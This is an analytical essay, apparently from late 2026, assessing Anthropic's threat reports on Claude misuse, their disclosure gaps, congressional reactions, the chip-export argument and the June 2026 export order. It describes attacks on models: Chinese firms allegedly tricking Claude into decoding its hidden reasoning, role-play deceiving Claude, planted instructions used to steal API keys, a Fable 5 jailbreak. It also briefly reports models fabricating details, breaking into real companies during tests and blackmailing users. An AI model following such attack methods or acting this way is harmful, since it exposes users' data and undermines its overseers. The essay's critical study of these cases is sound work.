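The red team's weapons tests suggest that any copying had not enabled Chinese models to match Claude by September. Kimi K3 was nearly as good as Opus 5 at identifying where photographs were taken to within a kilometre, but did much worse in the simulated drone launches.

Anthropic also warns that copied abilities will reach China's military, police and intelligence services. Just Security makes the same argument, citing China's policy of sharing civilian technology with its armed forces. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user probably linked to the Chinese military asked what appeared to be Kimi to analyse camera footage of one person. In another, engineers were building a police system with what they thought was DeepSeek. These cases suggest that Chinese security bodies use Chinese models. But Moonshot and DeepSeek had passed the requests to Claude, so the immediate problem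 was hidden access to Claude itself rather than the abilities of a copy.

The White House has been less consistent about the danger. According to Axios, Kratsios argued in an April memo that models built on distillation had "fragile foundations" and that their makers should have little confidence in them. If the copied abilities are that fragile, they pose less of a threat.

The privacy complaint applies regardless of how much any model improved. Anthropic says DeepSeek, Moonshot and Xiaomi sent their users' conversations to Claude, including names, email addresses and company data. One exchange contained working credentials for a Russian government database. Xiaomi allegedly saved its customers' sessions and ran them through Claude later, rather than using Claude to answer the customers. Caixin, a Chinese business publication, put the exposure of Chinese users' data in its headline.

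If the account is accurate, customers had good reason to feel deceived about who would see their data. Anthropic admits it doesn't know whether Moonshot told its customers, and it found no indication that Xiaomi had exposed Americans' data. The handling of customer data is a serious matter for privacy regulators, but it isn't evidence that the copied models are dangerous.

### Heavy use and copying

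AI developers also send models millions of requests for ordinary reasons, such as writing software, cleaning up data and grading other models' answers. Lambert describes most distillation as fairly benign processing of this kind, and notes that training on the outputs of any model you don't own is arguably distillation. Some of what Anthropic says Alibaba did, such as using Claude to help build its internal systems, resembles what many paying customers do.

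Anthropic looks for huge volumes of repetitive requests, spread over coordinated accounts and aimed at a few skills that are valuable for training. This test is sensible, but it can't be perfect. The joint advisory recommends that companies secretly alter their answers to suspected distillers. As The Next Web pointed out, a wrongly suspected customer would get worse answers and have no way to know.

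Critics also accuse Anthropic of inconsistency. Lichtenberg (2026) compared its February accusations with the $1.5 billion it agreed to pay authors in a settlement over pirated books. The disputes are fairly similar, because both are partly about how a company obtained its training material. The Zyphra researcher argues that American companies also distil, but from people, since they pay experts to solve problems and write down their reasoning. Those experts agreed to provide training material, but Anthropic and the writers whose books were pirated did not. Anthropic's own conduct weakens its moral complaint, but doesn't affect whether Alibaba or Moonshot did what Anthropic says.

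## How much the reports disclose, and what can be checked

Only Anthropic holds the records behind the figures for copied exchanges and most of the claims in its other threat reports. The amount of supporting evidence it publishes has varied considerably. The table compares its four threat reports with the June 2026 study of banned accounts, which is a statistical paper rather than a set of cases.

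| | March 2025 | August 2025 | November 2025 | June 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indicators of compromise | None | One seller's site and email address | None | None | In most hacking cases and some others |
| Named actors | None | Known North Korean campaign; otherwise labels | A label and a country | One label | Many companies and state bodies |
| Named victims | None | None | None | None | Some targets of propaganda and surveillance, but no hacked organisations |
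| Basis for attribution | No firm attribution | Brief, in some cases | None | Not attempted | Usually a summary, sometimes with a confidence level |
| Sample prompts or code | None | Simulations | None | None | Short quotations and a list of attackers' reusable instructions |
| Safeguard failures admitted | Implied | Implied | Role-play deceived Claude | None specific | Yes, in several cases |
| Totals or rates | Within one case | Within cases | Within one case | Across 832 accounts | Within cases, plus one 30-day search |
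| Outside confirmation | None | Of some crimes, but not Claude's role | None public | Verizon used the same data | Partial, in a few cases |

### What a defender needs

Anthropic's *Disrupting AI espionage*, the short announcement of the November 2025 case, says Anthropic published the case to help others "strengthen their own cyber defenses". A security team at a hospital or bank would first want to know whether the same attacker has been in its network. To check, the team needs something to search for, such as a network address, and the dates when the attacker used it, because addresses are reassigned.

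Even one server address can help analysts find others. Team Cymru's post *GRIMBOLT C2 Infrastructure Recon* starts from a single server that a hacking group used to control its malware. The company, which sells network data, records which network hosts the server, which connections it accepts and the name on its security certificate. It then searches for other servers that match on all three, because they probably belong to the same group.

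Outsiders can also find things the publisher missed. In August 2026, Google published 72 web domains so that companies could block an extortion group. *Modus Operandi UNC6671* (cyberwarrior76, 2026) treats them as a four-month record of the group's behavior and reports seven findings that weren't in Google's reporting. cyberwarrior76 also published the data and code so that readers could check the work.

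Attackers can quickly replace domains and addresses, so a good report also describes how they behave and how to look for that behaviour. For example, a Microsoft report on malicious advertising includes indicators, detection details and "hunting guidance", which is advice on what to search for in a company's own records.

By this standard, the first threat report, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025), contains almost nothing a defender can use. Besides the influence operation, it covers someone collecting leaked passwords for security cameras, a recruitment scam in Eastern Europe, and a novice who built malware. Anthropic published no domains, addresses or files for these three cases, and had not confirmed that any of the schemes worked.

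The August 2025 report is somewhat better. Anthropic explained that the British seller's ransomware encrypts the first 256 kilobytes of each file, adds ".enc" to its name, and deletes the backup copies that Windows keeps, all of which defenders can watch for. But Anthropic left out the fingerprints of the Russian-speaking developer's malware, even though samples were already on VirusTotal. The fingerprints would have let other researchers find and study the samples without teaching anyone how to write the malware.

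The November report is the least useful for defenders searching their networks for signs of an attack, because it lacks the indicators its critics asked for. It does describe how the attackers divided the work between Claude and people, which may help defenders plan.

The June study is anonymised, so it can't help anyone find an intruder either, but it can help a security team decide what to prepare for. Guru and colleagues report that 80% of the users in their sample misused Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. But they chose accounts with enough detail to classify, and a coding tool that runs commands probably leaves a fuller record than a short chat. The share among all hackers who use Claude could therefore be lower.

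### Whether the September indicators answered the complaint

Anthropic published indicators for five of the six numbered groups in the hacking chapter. For the suspected ShinyHunters affiliates, these include where they sent stolen data, their Telegram groups, and the network addresses they attacked from. Another set covers GTG-50021, a group that sold cheap access to what it claimed was Claude. Its customers got a different model, along with software that stole their Anthropic logins. These indicators are especially useful because customers can check whether they bought from that group.

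Anthropic lists no indicators for the sixth group, in Changsha, and doesn't name the security product in which the group confirmed several unknown flaws. Withholding the name makes sense until the maker has fixed the flaws, but Anthropic doesn't say whether it told the maker. Its general statement that it shares intelligence "where appropriate" doesn't settle this, and companies that rely on the product can't tell whether anyone is working on a fix.

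Some of the published indicators will also become less useful over time. The Russian-speaking group rebuilt its malware whenever a security product detected it, so the fingerprint of an old version may match nothing now. One suspected ShinyHunters affiliate used ten rented Amazon cloud machines, and Amazon can later reassign their addresses to innocent customers. A match is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove a break-in.

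The delay before publication makes this worse. On the day the report came out, a company that keeps network records for six months could search back only to about 10 March, so it would miss an attack that ended in December. Anthropic may have warned known victims much earlier, but public indicators are mainly for victims it hasn't identified.

In the surveillance chapter, the "indicators" listed for the Chinese operations are mostly targets, report templates and official vocabulary. They would hardly help someone search a network, but another AI company could use them to recognise the same user. A 2025 article listed in the AI Incident Database similarly argues that prompts are a new kind of indicator. The Bangladeshi propagandist's program, for example, always asked for 15 headlines, three stories and 15 image descriptions, a pattern that other AI companies could look for in their own records.

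As of early December 2026, nobody seems to have published results from searches using Anthropic's indicators. Most public responses repeated the findings. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) called the report the company's most detailed account of misuse, which is fair, but a detailed report isn't necessarily useful to a defender. Miessler's *Anthropic's Misuse Report, Condensed to 117 Findings* (2026) is a largely AI-written digest with a warning that "we did not independently verify any of it".

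The September report gives defenders indicators to search for, which answers the complaint that Anthropic had given them none. It is not known whether the indicators have caught anyone. No results have been published, but that is only weak evidence that the indicators are poor, since a company that discovers a break-in this way has little reason to announce it.

### What Anthropic leaves out, and why

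Secrecy is reasonable in principle when it protects victims or users' privacy, avoids disturbing live investigations, or avoids teaching attackers. These reasons justify some of the gaps in the reports much better than others.

| What is missing | Best reason for withholding it | What Anthropic could publish anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Full conversations with Claude | Privacy, victims and teaching attackers | Short excerpts with identifying details removed |
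| Names of hacked organisations | Protecting victims | How many it confirmed, by country and industry |
| Number of cases investigated | None of the four | The number, and how it chose which to publish |
| Share of bans that were mistaken | None of the four | An error rate from a random sample |
| Time between first misuse and ban | Live investigations, for a while | The typical time for closed cases |
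| Total misuse, including what it missed | Nobody knows the number | An estimate, with the method |

The case for protecting victims is strong. Extortionists threaten to embarrass organisations in public, and naming the victims in a report would partly carry out that threat. Conversations may also contain stolen medical or bank records, so publishing them would expose people a second time.

Anthropic used a similar argument for the scientists in its biology cases, whom it did not accuse of intending harm. It did name the French and Turkish companies it linked to influence operations. The distinction is reasonable, but a company that Anthropic publicly accuses needs to see enough evidence to answer the accusation.

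The argument that disclosure could teach attackers is less convincing because Anthropic applies it unevenly. The security blogger mbgsec (2025) noted that the November report, despite its omissions, contained a "blueprint" that a capable hacker could follow to reproduce the attack. The description of the attackers' framework would help a copycat much more than a list of their addresses would have.

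In September, Anthropic described a way around one of its own protections. To keep competitors from training on Claude's reasoning, it hides the full text and returns a coded reference instead. Moonshot and DeepSeek allegedly saved these references, started a new session, and got Claude to turn them back into text. Anthropic published this before it had finished introducing stronger defences. It may have judged that the companies most likely to use the method already knew it, but the same argument would apply to many details it withholds elsewhere.

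None of the four reasons explains why Anthropic doesn't say how many cases it investigated. Readers need the number because the company has described its selections inconsistently. In March 2025, it called its cases "representative of broader patterns", but in September 2026 it warned that they weren't typical. Forty published cases would be a fair guide to what its investigators see if there were 50 in total, but rare exceptions if there were 5,000.

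Another gap is how long misuse goes undetected. Anthropic described its intelligence programme in 2025 as a safety net for harm that its standard detection doesn't catch, so many of the published cases may have got past the automatic systems first. In August 2025, Anthropic said that investigators had found both the extortionist and the Chinese actor in Vietnam through "ad hoc threat hunting", and the Chinese actor's campaign lasted nine months. If Anthropic published a typical time to detection each year, readers could see whether the safety net was getting faster. Attackers might learn from it roughly how long they have, but an average of old cases would be a poor guide to any particular account.

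Anthropic also doesn't always say whether it warned the people affected. It worked with victims of the suspected ShinyHunters affiliates. In another September case, people linked to the exiled Iranian opposition group MEK had an AI agent read roughly 8,400 posts by a real activist and then imitate the activist on Telegram. The agent talked to the activist's contacts, and the operators compiled psychological profiles of dozens of people in Iran. Anthropic doesn't say whether anyone warned the activist or the people in the profiles. A warning could be dangerous in Iran, but Anthropic could say whether it had considered one.

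### Comparison with OpenAI, Google and Microsoft

OpenAI is the closest comparison because it also sees what people ask a model but usually not what happens in a victim's network. It also chooses which cases to report. It disclosed more about victims than Anthropic did by giving an estimate for the fake dating agency in Indonesia. The figure is probably rough, since an AI company can't easily count payments made elsewhere, but it gives readers some sense of the harm.

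Microsoft and Google have a clear advantage in publishing indicators and attributing attacks because they run email, cloud and security services, and so see many attacks from the victim's side. They can publish a fake login page's address without revealing anyone's conversation with a chatbot. This may be partly why Microsoft could give fuller reasons than Anthropic for attributing the hotel attacks.

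The Microsoft advertising report and Google's list of 72 domains concern ordinary hacking, not misuse of the companies' own AI models. They show what a good security report can contain, but they aren't evidence that either company is more open than Anthropic about its own products. Anthropic admitted that its safeguards failed in the Chinese police cases, and a report on someone else's malware contains no comparable admission.

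Neither Google nor Microsoft names every victim, and their reports also describe the cases they chose to investigate. Anthropic therefore followed normal practice in the security industry when it left victims unnamed, though omitting indicators in 2025 was unusual.

### Who could check more

Public catalogues spread Anthropic's findings without confirming them. MITRE has an entry on the November campaign, and Malpedia, a malware catalogue run by the German research institute Fraunhofer FKIE, lists Anthropic's reports and 37 GTG numbers from September. These entries help researchers find the same case under one name, but errors in the names can still cause confusion. The Chinese espionage group GTG-1002 appears as "GTG-10002" in one place in the September report. Academic work has also used the reports as evidence, but the paper that criticised the Breakout Scale, for example, did not test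 whether Anthropic's account was right.

Other companies can check more because they hold different records. X could check whether the thousand fake accounts in the Malaysian case behaved as Anthropic described. Google could check much of the dating-app case, since the studio used its cloud service as well as its app store. Apple and Google might also know how much some users paid, though they would probably see only part of the money because the apps could send payments through outside processors.

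Customers whose access keys were stolen can compare Anthropic's account with their own bills. If one published the comparison, it would be better evidence than another article based on the report.

Governments can demand records, interview suspects and ask other countries for help. The American advisory on distillation already gives one of Anthropic's accounts some official support. But Malaysia's regulator did not get answers quickly when it asked about the election platform.

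An independent evaluator with access to Anthropic's files could check the figures that no outside company holds. METR already has an agreement of this kind for the break-ins during Anthropic's own hacking tests. For misuse, an evaluator could review the evidence behind a random sample of bans. If it checked 200 and found ten mistakes, the estimated error rate would be 5%, with a likely range of about 3% to 9%. Applied to the 11.4 million accounts banned in the first half of 2026, even 3% would mean about 340,000 mistaken bans. Reviewing a sample that small would take little work and would give a better measure of false bans than the number of successful appeals does.

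Anthropic could also publish a hash of its file on each misuse case, with the evidence for attribution included in the file, as its red team does with unpublished vulnerability reports. If Anthropic later released the file, readers could confirm that it had not rewritten its reasoning since publishing the hash.

The law requires much less disclosure than Anthropic's public reports provide. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, requires developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state, normally within 15 days. For misuse, the threshold is tied to catastrophes, such as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. None of the published hacking, fraud or influence cases clearly reaches that threshold. The act also exempts incident reports from public-records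 requests, so the public would see only an anonymised yearly summary.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. These include deaths, serious damage to health or property, and serious disruption of critical infrastructure. This requirement covers more than California's law, but it would still leave out most attempts that Anthropic stopped early. The Act also doesn't require the AI Office to publish the reports it receives.

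## Who benefits from the reports

In the September 2026 report, Anthropic wrote that it has "a responsibility to disclose" misuse of its services and hopes to help other AI developers, governments and civil society. Its critics suspect that the reports mainly help Anthropic.

### What defenders got

The best-documented help to defenders came from what Anthropic shared privately rather than from its published reports. Microsoft thanked Anthropic for helping it investigate the hotel Wi-Fi attacks, and warned the public about them more than a month before Anthropic did. Anthropic also reported flaws directly to software maintainers, who could fix them before reading about them in an Anthropic publication. By November 2026, maintainers had patched 629 of these flaws.

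Anthropic benefits from such exchanges too. Tips from OpenAI and All Eyes on Wagner led it to propagandists in Kenya and Bangui whom it might otherwise have missed. Publishing cases may encourage others to send tips, since it shows that Anthropic will look into them.

There is little evidence of what governments did with the information. After the GTG-2002 extortion campaign, Anthropic shared technical indicators with the authorities but did not report any result. At a congressional hearing in December 2025, Representative Josh Brecheen asked Logan Graham, who leads the red team, which part of the Department of Homeland Security deserved thanks for working with Anthropic. Graham could not name one and offered to follow up. His answer is weak evidence that nobody there had helped, because the Threat Intelligence team, not Graham's, handles such cases.

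Published reports matter most to defenders who have no sharing agreement with Anthropic. These defenders can learn general lessons even from a report without indicators. Mishcon de Reya, for example, summarised the study of 832 banned accounts for business readers in June 2026. But it is unclear whether any of those readers changed their defences.

### What Congress did with the November report

The November 2025 report on Chinese espionage got Congress's attention. Within two weeks, three Republican chairmen had invited Anthropic, Google and the security company Quantum XChange to testify, according to the House Homeland Security Committee's *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025). In their letter to Anthropic, the chairmen recognised its "central role" in detecting and disrupting the campaign.

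Anthropic's head of national security, Tarun Chhabra, appeared before a Senate subcommittee on 2 December for a hearing on competition with China (Chhabra, 2025, in *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*). Graham testified to two House subcommittees on 17 December, and members focused on Anthropic's report, according to IAPP's *US House subcommittees explore cybersecurity implications of AI, quantum computing*.

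Graham gave the House Homeland Security Committee some details that Anthropic had left out of its report. The official record, *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026), includes his statement that Anthropic detected the campaign within two weeks of the first confirmed attack activity. He gave much the same reasons for blaming the Chinese state as Jacob Klein had given CyberScoop, and added that the hackers took lunch breaks.

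Lawmakers also repeated a misleading version of the case. Brecheen said complex attacks could now run with "little to no human interaction", a reading Anthropic's announcement had encouraged. Graham said in his written testimony that people had to make several key decisions and that Claude frequently made things up, but in his opening statement he called the campaign "largely autonomous" and didn't mention the fabrications.

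Graham asked Congress to give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation a basis in law. The center tests new models for the government under voluntary agreements. He also asked for better channels for sharing information about threats, and for more effort to give defenders access to AI models.

Members of both parties were sympathetic to the second request. Brecheen wanted agencies to share information faster. Two Democrats, Shri Thanedar and Bennie Thompson, wanted a long-term renewal of a 2015 law that protects companies from liability when they share information about cyber threats. Andy Ogles, who chaired the hearing, suggested his subcommittee could form a working group, according to Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity Thought Bubble*.

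Many members used the hearing to argue for positions they already held. Thanedar attacked President Trump's decision to let Nvidia sell advanced chips to China, and Thompson criticised staff cuts at the government's cybersecurity agency. The report gave them an occasion to raise these issues but had little bearing on whether they were right.

### The argument about chips

Anthropic used the case similarly. In his written testimony, Graham argued that Chinese state hackers had used Claude because American limits on chip exports had left China without an equally good model. Anthropic could catch the hackers, he said, because they had to use an American service. He warned that if Congress relaxed the limits, China might train its own models for such attacks, and "we simply won't see the attacks coming".

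This argument is reasonable, but one campaign can't establish it. Anthropic doesn't know why the group chose Claude. Some Chinese hackers have since run downloadable models instead, so the limits haven't forced all of them onto American services. The argument also suits Anthropic commercially, because Chinese AI companies compete with it and would benefit from better chips.

In February 2026, Anthropic accused Chinese companies of copying Claude. According to Digital Watch's *Anthropic uncovers large-scale AI model theft operations*, the company argued that copying undermines export controls and can make foreign developers' progress look more independent than it is. Anthropic can use these arguments to explain almost any outcome, crediting the controls if Chinese models lag behind and blaming copying if they catch up. Either explanation may be true, but Anthropic would need to say what evidence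 would convince it that the controls had failed.

Lawmakers seem receptive. In 2026, Graham and a colleague led a closed briefing on Claude Mythos. A person who attended told CyberScoop that members of both parties focused on preserving America's advantage in AI, which "basically came down to preserving our edge on compute power". Graham had asked for something similar in December, though the members may already have held this view.

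Anthropic also wants more regulation at home, and was promoting an AI bill that leaked in October 2026. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in a June essay that the government should be able to block a model if outside assessors find "unacceptable risks" (quoted in *Anthropic, please don't ruin bio for everyone*). The red team's tests support this proposal better than the threat reports do. Nearly all the misuse in the September report involved Claude's ordinary commercial models, which such a rule would probably have allowed.

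### What customers got

The September report's most practical advice is about access keys, the codes that let a company's software use Claude. Anthropic described a Russian-speaking criminal, GTG-50020, who had previously attacked hotel-booking and financial technology companies. This person stole an AI vendor's keys by slipping malicious instructions into the vendor's automated testing system. The criminal used the keys for further attacks and tried similar techniques on about thirty AI companies in roughly four days. The goal was to reach an unreleased Claude model, but every attempt failed.

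The activist who attacked European political organisations relied entirely on stolen keys for a month. Criminals often find keys that developers have accidentally left in public code, phone apps or websites.

Anthropic therefore advises customers to guard AI keys as carefully as the credentials for their most important systems, and to buy access only through authorised channels. Companies can follow this advice immediately, and it also benefits Anthropic, which has less control over who uses Claude when people buy from unofficial resellers. Anthropic stresses that the thieves took the keys from customers' systems and never broke into its own. This is useful to know, but it also places responsibility on the customers.

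Customers may be glad that Anthropic catches criminals, but catching them requires examining what people do with Claude. Anthropic requires customer data for its Fable model to be kept for 30 days. It admitted in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that this carries "real costs for us with customers". Reports of misuse that Anthropic could see only by looking across many conversations help to justify the policy.

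Anthropic's disclosures about its safeguards are not always reassuring either. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), by a security researcher, points out that the company raised two of its four main risk ratings from "very low" to "low" in August 2026. One of the increases followed the lapse in the biological filters on contractors' platforms.

Anthropic often announces a danger and a remedy together. It launched Project Glasswing alongside the red team's results for Mythos Preview, and it opened a wider programme of vetted access less than a month after the September threat report. Graham told Congress about an Anthropic tool that checks code for flaws. Security companies commonly sell their products this way. A company that discovers a serious problem should also try to solve it, so the timing isn't evidence that the danger is exaggerated. Mozilla's repairs to Firefox were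 good publicity for Claude, but they are still useful.

### The charge of marketing and regulatory capture

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made the best-known accusation against the November report. According to The Stack, he wrote that Anthropic was "scaring everyone with dubious studies" to get open-source models regulated out of existence. When Senator Chris Murphy reacted to the report with alarm, LeCun told him he was being "played by people who want regulatory capture". Regulatory capture is when a company or industry gets regulation to serve its own interests instead of the public's.

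David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, had made a similar accusation a month earlier. He said Anthropic was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting start-ups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Sacks was responding to a post in which Jack Clark, the Anthropic co-founder to whom the red team answers, described his fears of AI and called it a mysterious creature. People sometimes cite Sacks's remarks as criticism of the threat reports, which were not the subject of his reply.

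Sacks was still making the charge in August 2026, after leaving the job. Fortune (2026) reported that he called Anthropic's vision "hubristic" on his podcast, after another investor repeated a second-hand account that Amodei had talked of Anthropic possibly becoming the world's only private company.

The charge that the reports serve Anthropic's own interests is strongest when it covers both marketing and regulation. Anthropic chooses which cases to publish, and outsiders can't check most of them. A report that a Chinese spy agency used Claude may convince buyers that Claude is very good and lawmakers that AI needs stricter rules. Anthropic already pays for extensive testing and monitoring, so it could comply with such rules more easily than a start-up could. A developer that lets people download its model can't monitor them at all. Anthropic would therefore benefit from public alarm even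 if the danger were smaller than it claims.

Some of Anthropic's own statements fit this account. Graham told Congress that the Chinese hackers misused an American model "because our technology represents the state-of-the-art". In *Spotting cybercrime is working for Anthropic's marketing* (Jones, 2025), a Semafor journalist also wrote, the day after the report, that the hackers' choice of Claude highlighted Anthropic's lead. *The Scariest Thing About Anthropic Is How Well they make Fear Resonate*, from the security company Ontinue, argues that business customers read about tests for dangerous abilities and conclude that the model "must be seriously capable".

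Anthropic has overstated Claude's hacking skills before. According to The Stack, Anthropic's head of security, Jason Clinton, claimed in 2024 that an early Opus model could find complex vulnerabilities with "trivial prompting". Sean Heelan, a security researcher, pointed out that the model appeared to have invented both the flaw and the fix in Clinton's example. Clinton replied that he had written the post for a non-expert audience. His claim was premature, though Claude did become good at finding flaws within two years.

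Publicity is also part of the red team's work. On his CV, Graham lists frequent briefings of allied governments and "top global media", including a feature on *60 Minutes*. The attention probably helped Anthropic's reputation before the company went public in November 2026, but this effect would be hard to separate from that of its rapid growth.

The charge of regulatory capture fits Anthropic's proposals less well. Graham didn't ask for restrictions on open-source models in his testimony. He proposed transparency rules for the largest developers, which would spare most start-ups. LeCun's concern has some basis in the case of chip export limits, which would hurt Chinese developers of downloadable models, but these limits wouldn't stop Meta from releasing one. The blocking power in Amodei's essay is a greater threat to open models, since a developer can't withdraw a model that people have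 already downloaded.

LeCun and Sacks had interests of their own. LeCun worked at Meta, which gave away its Llama models, and Sacks is a venture capitalist. Having an interest doesn't make them wrong or Anthropic's reports false.

Clark called Sacks's attack "perplexing" and said that Anthropic agreed with the administration on many issues, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. In an October 2025 response quoted by Market Briefs, Amodei promised to make useful products and speak honestly about risks and benefits. These replies describe Anthropic's intentions, which outsiders can't verify, so its publications are better evidence.

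### Reports that are both useful to Anthropic and true

Anthropic's most persuasive defence is that it publishes its failures. Some admissions do it little harm, since readers who learn that spies fooled Claude into helping them also learn that spies wanted to use it. Others are harder to explain as advertising, such as its reports that Claude invented passwords, helped Chinese police over many sessions, and broke into real companies during tests. Anthropic later withdrew part of its first explanation for the break-ins because the explanation had been too favourable to the models.

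A second defence is that disclosures can damage a company. Jones cites research finding that scandals make people less likely to buy from a company, and that repetitive or vague disclosures can make consumers sceptical. Yet Jones also judged that Anthropic's disclosures had strengthened its reputation for transparency, so by late 2025 the risk seemed to have been worthwhile.

The argument against silence is stronger. Anthropic holds nearly all the evidence about how people misuse Claude, so if it had published nothing, outsiders would know very little. It could still have warned victims and other companies privately, but Congress would have had less to ask about and critics no claims to dispute.

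A report can benefit its author and still be true. A drug company profits when a trial finds that its drug works, but the finding may well be correct. The profit is a reason to check the trial, and particularly to ask whether the company ran others it didn't publish.

Threat reports could have the same problem even if every case is accurate. Suppose a company investigates 100 cases and finds that its model was very useful to the criminals in 20 of them and nearly useless in the other 80. If it publishes eight of the 20 and two of the 80, readers will think the model is very useful in 80% of cases. This can happen without dishonesty because investigators prefer interesting cases, which usually make the model look powerful.

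Anthropic could best answer the charge by publishing the total number of cases it has investigated. It would also help if its short announcements and testimony stated the same limitations as its detailed reports, because politicians otherwise tend to hear the most dramatic version.

Another test is whether Anthropic publishes findings that weaken its own case for regulation, such as evidence that its safeguards send attackers to other models without reducing the harm they do. It has published some such evidence, including a report that the Malian surveillance system kept running on a local model after the ban. That finding suggests that bans by one company achieve little, though Anthropic could also use it to argue for rules that cover everyone.

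### The June 2026 order

Anthropic's warnings may also have contributed to its most serious dispute with the US government. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered it to get a licence before giving any foreigner access to its Mythos and Fable models. The order covered foreigners anywhere, including Anthropic's foreign employees, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public three days earlier. To comply, it switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all customers, including Americans.

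Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* noted that the government did not publish the order, but a US official confirmed the order in The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access*. Anthropic said the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The company understood that the government had learned of a jailbreak for Fable 5, which essentially involved asking the model to read a particular set of code and fix the flaws. Anthropic reviewed a demonstration and found that it had revealed only a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, which other public models could also find.

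The anonymous biologist who criticised Anthropic's work on biosecurity wrote that the company had partly brought the order on itself. Around the launch of Fable 5, Amodei had published the essay calling for a power to block models, in which he also compared AI to nuclear weapons. The biologist conceded that Amodei had not asked for export controls on models.

The red team's findings are more likely than the essay to have influenced officials. In April, Anthropic had announced that Mythos Preview was too dangerous to release publicly because of its hacking skills. Officials who believed this had good reason to worry about a way around the safeguards on a later model. But no public document shows that they relied on the findings, and they may have had other reasons to act. The Defense Department had already labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" in March, according to Arab News' *Anthropic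 cuts access to powerful AI models over government 'national security' order* (2026).

The findings put Anthropic in an awkward position. It had told the public for two months that its new models were exceptionally good at hacking, and then had to argue that what the jailbreak revealed was ordinary. Both claims can be true, because finding a few simple flaws is far easier than writing the attacks described in April. But the distinction is hard to explain to worried officials, especially after a short report of a jailbreak.

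Anthropic had also asked for export controls, but on chips. Bloomberg's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called the order an unprecedented application of export law because it restricted merely using a model. Anthropic objected to the process and said a government power to block models should be transparent, fair and based on technical facts. This was consistent with Amodei's essay, in which he wanted a third party to assess a model before the government blocked it.

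The Commerce Department ended the order on 30 June, after 18 days, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*. The order applied only to Anthropic, so its competitors could sell their best models while Anthropic could not. This is some evidence that alarm about AI doesn't reliably benefit Anthropic, though it doesn't rule out a lobbying strategy that misfired.

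Anthropic continued to speak out afterwards. On 23 July, Fox Business reported that Graham was calling for industry-wide safety standards and warning that models can hack systems and blackmail users. An order had singled out Anthropic, so the company had an obvious commercial reason to prefer rules that apply to everyone.
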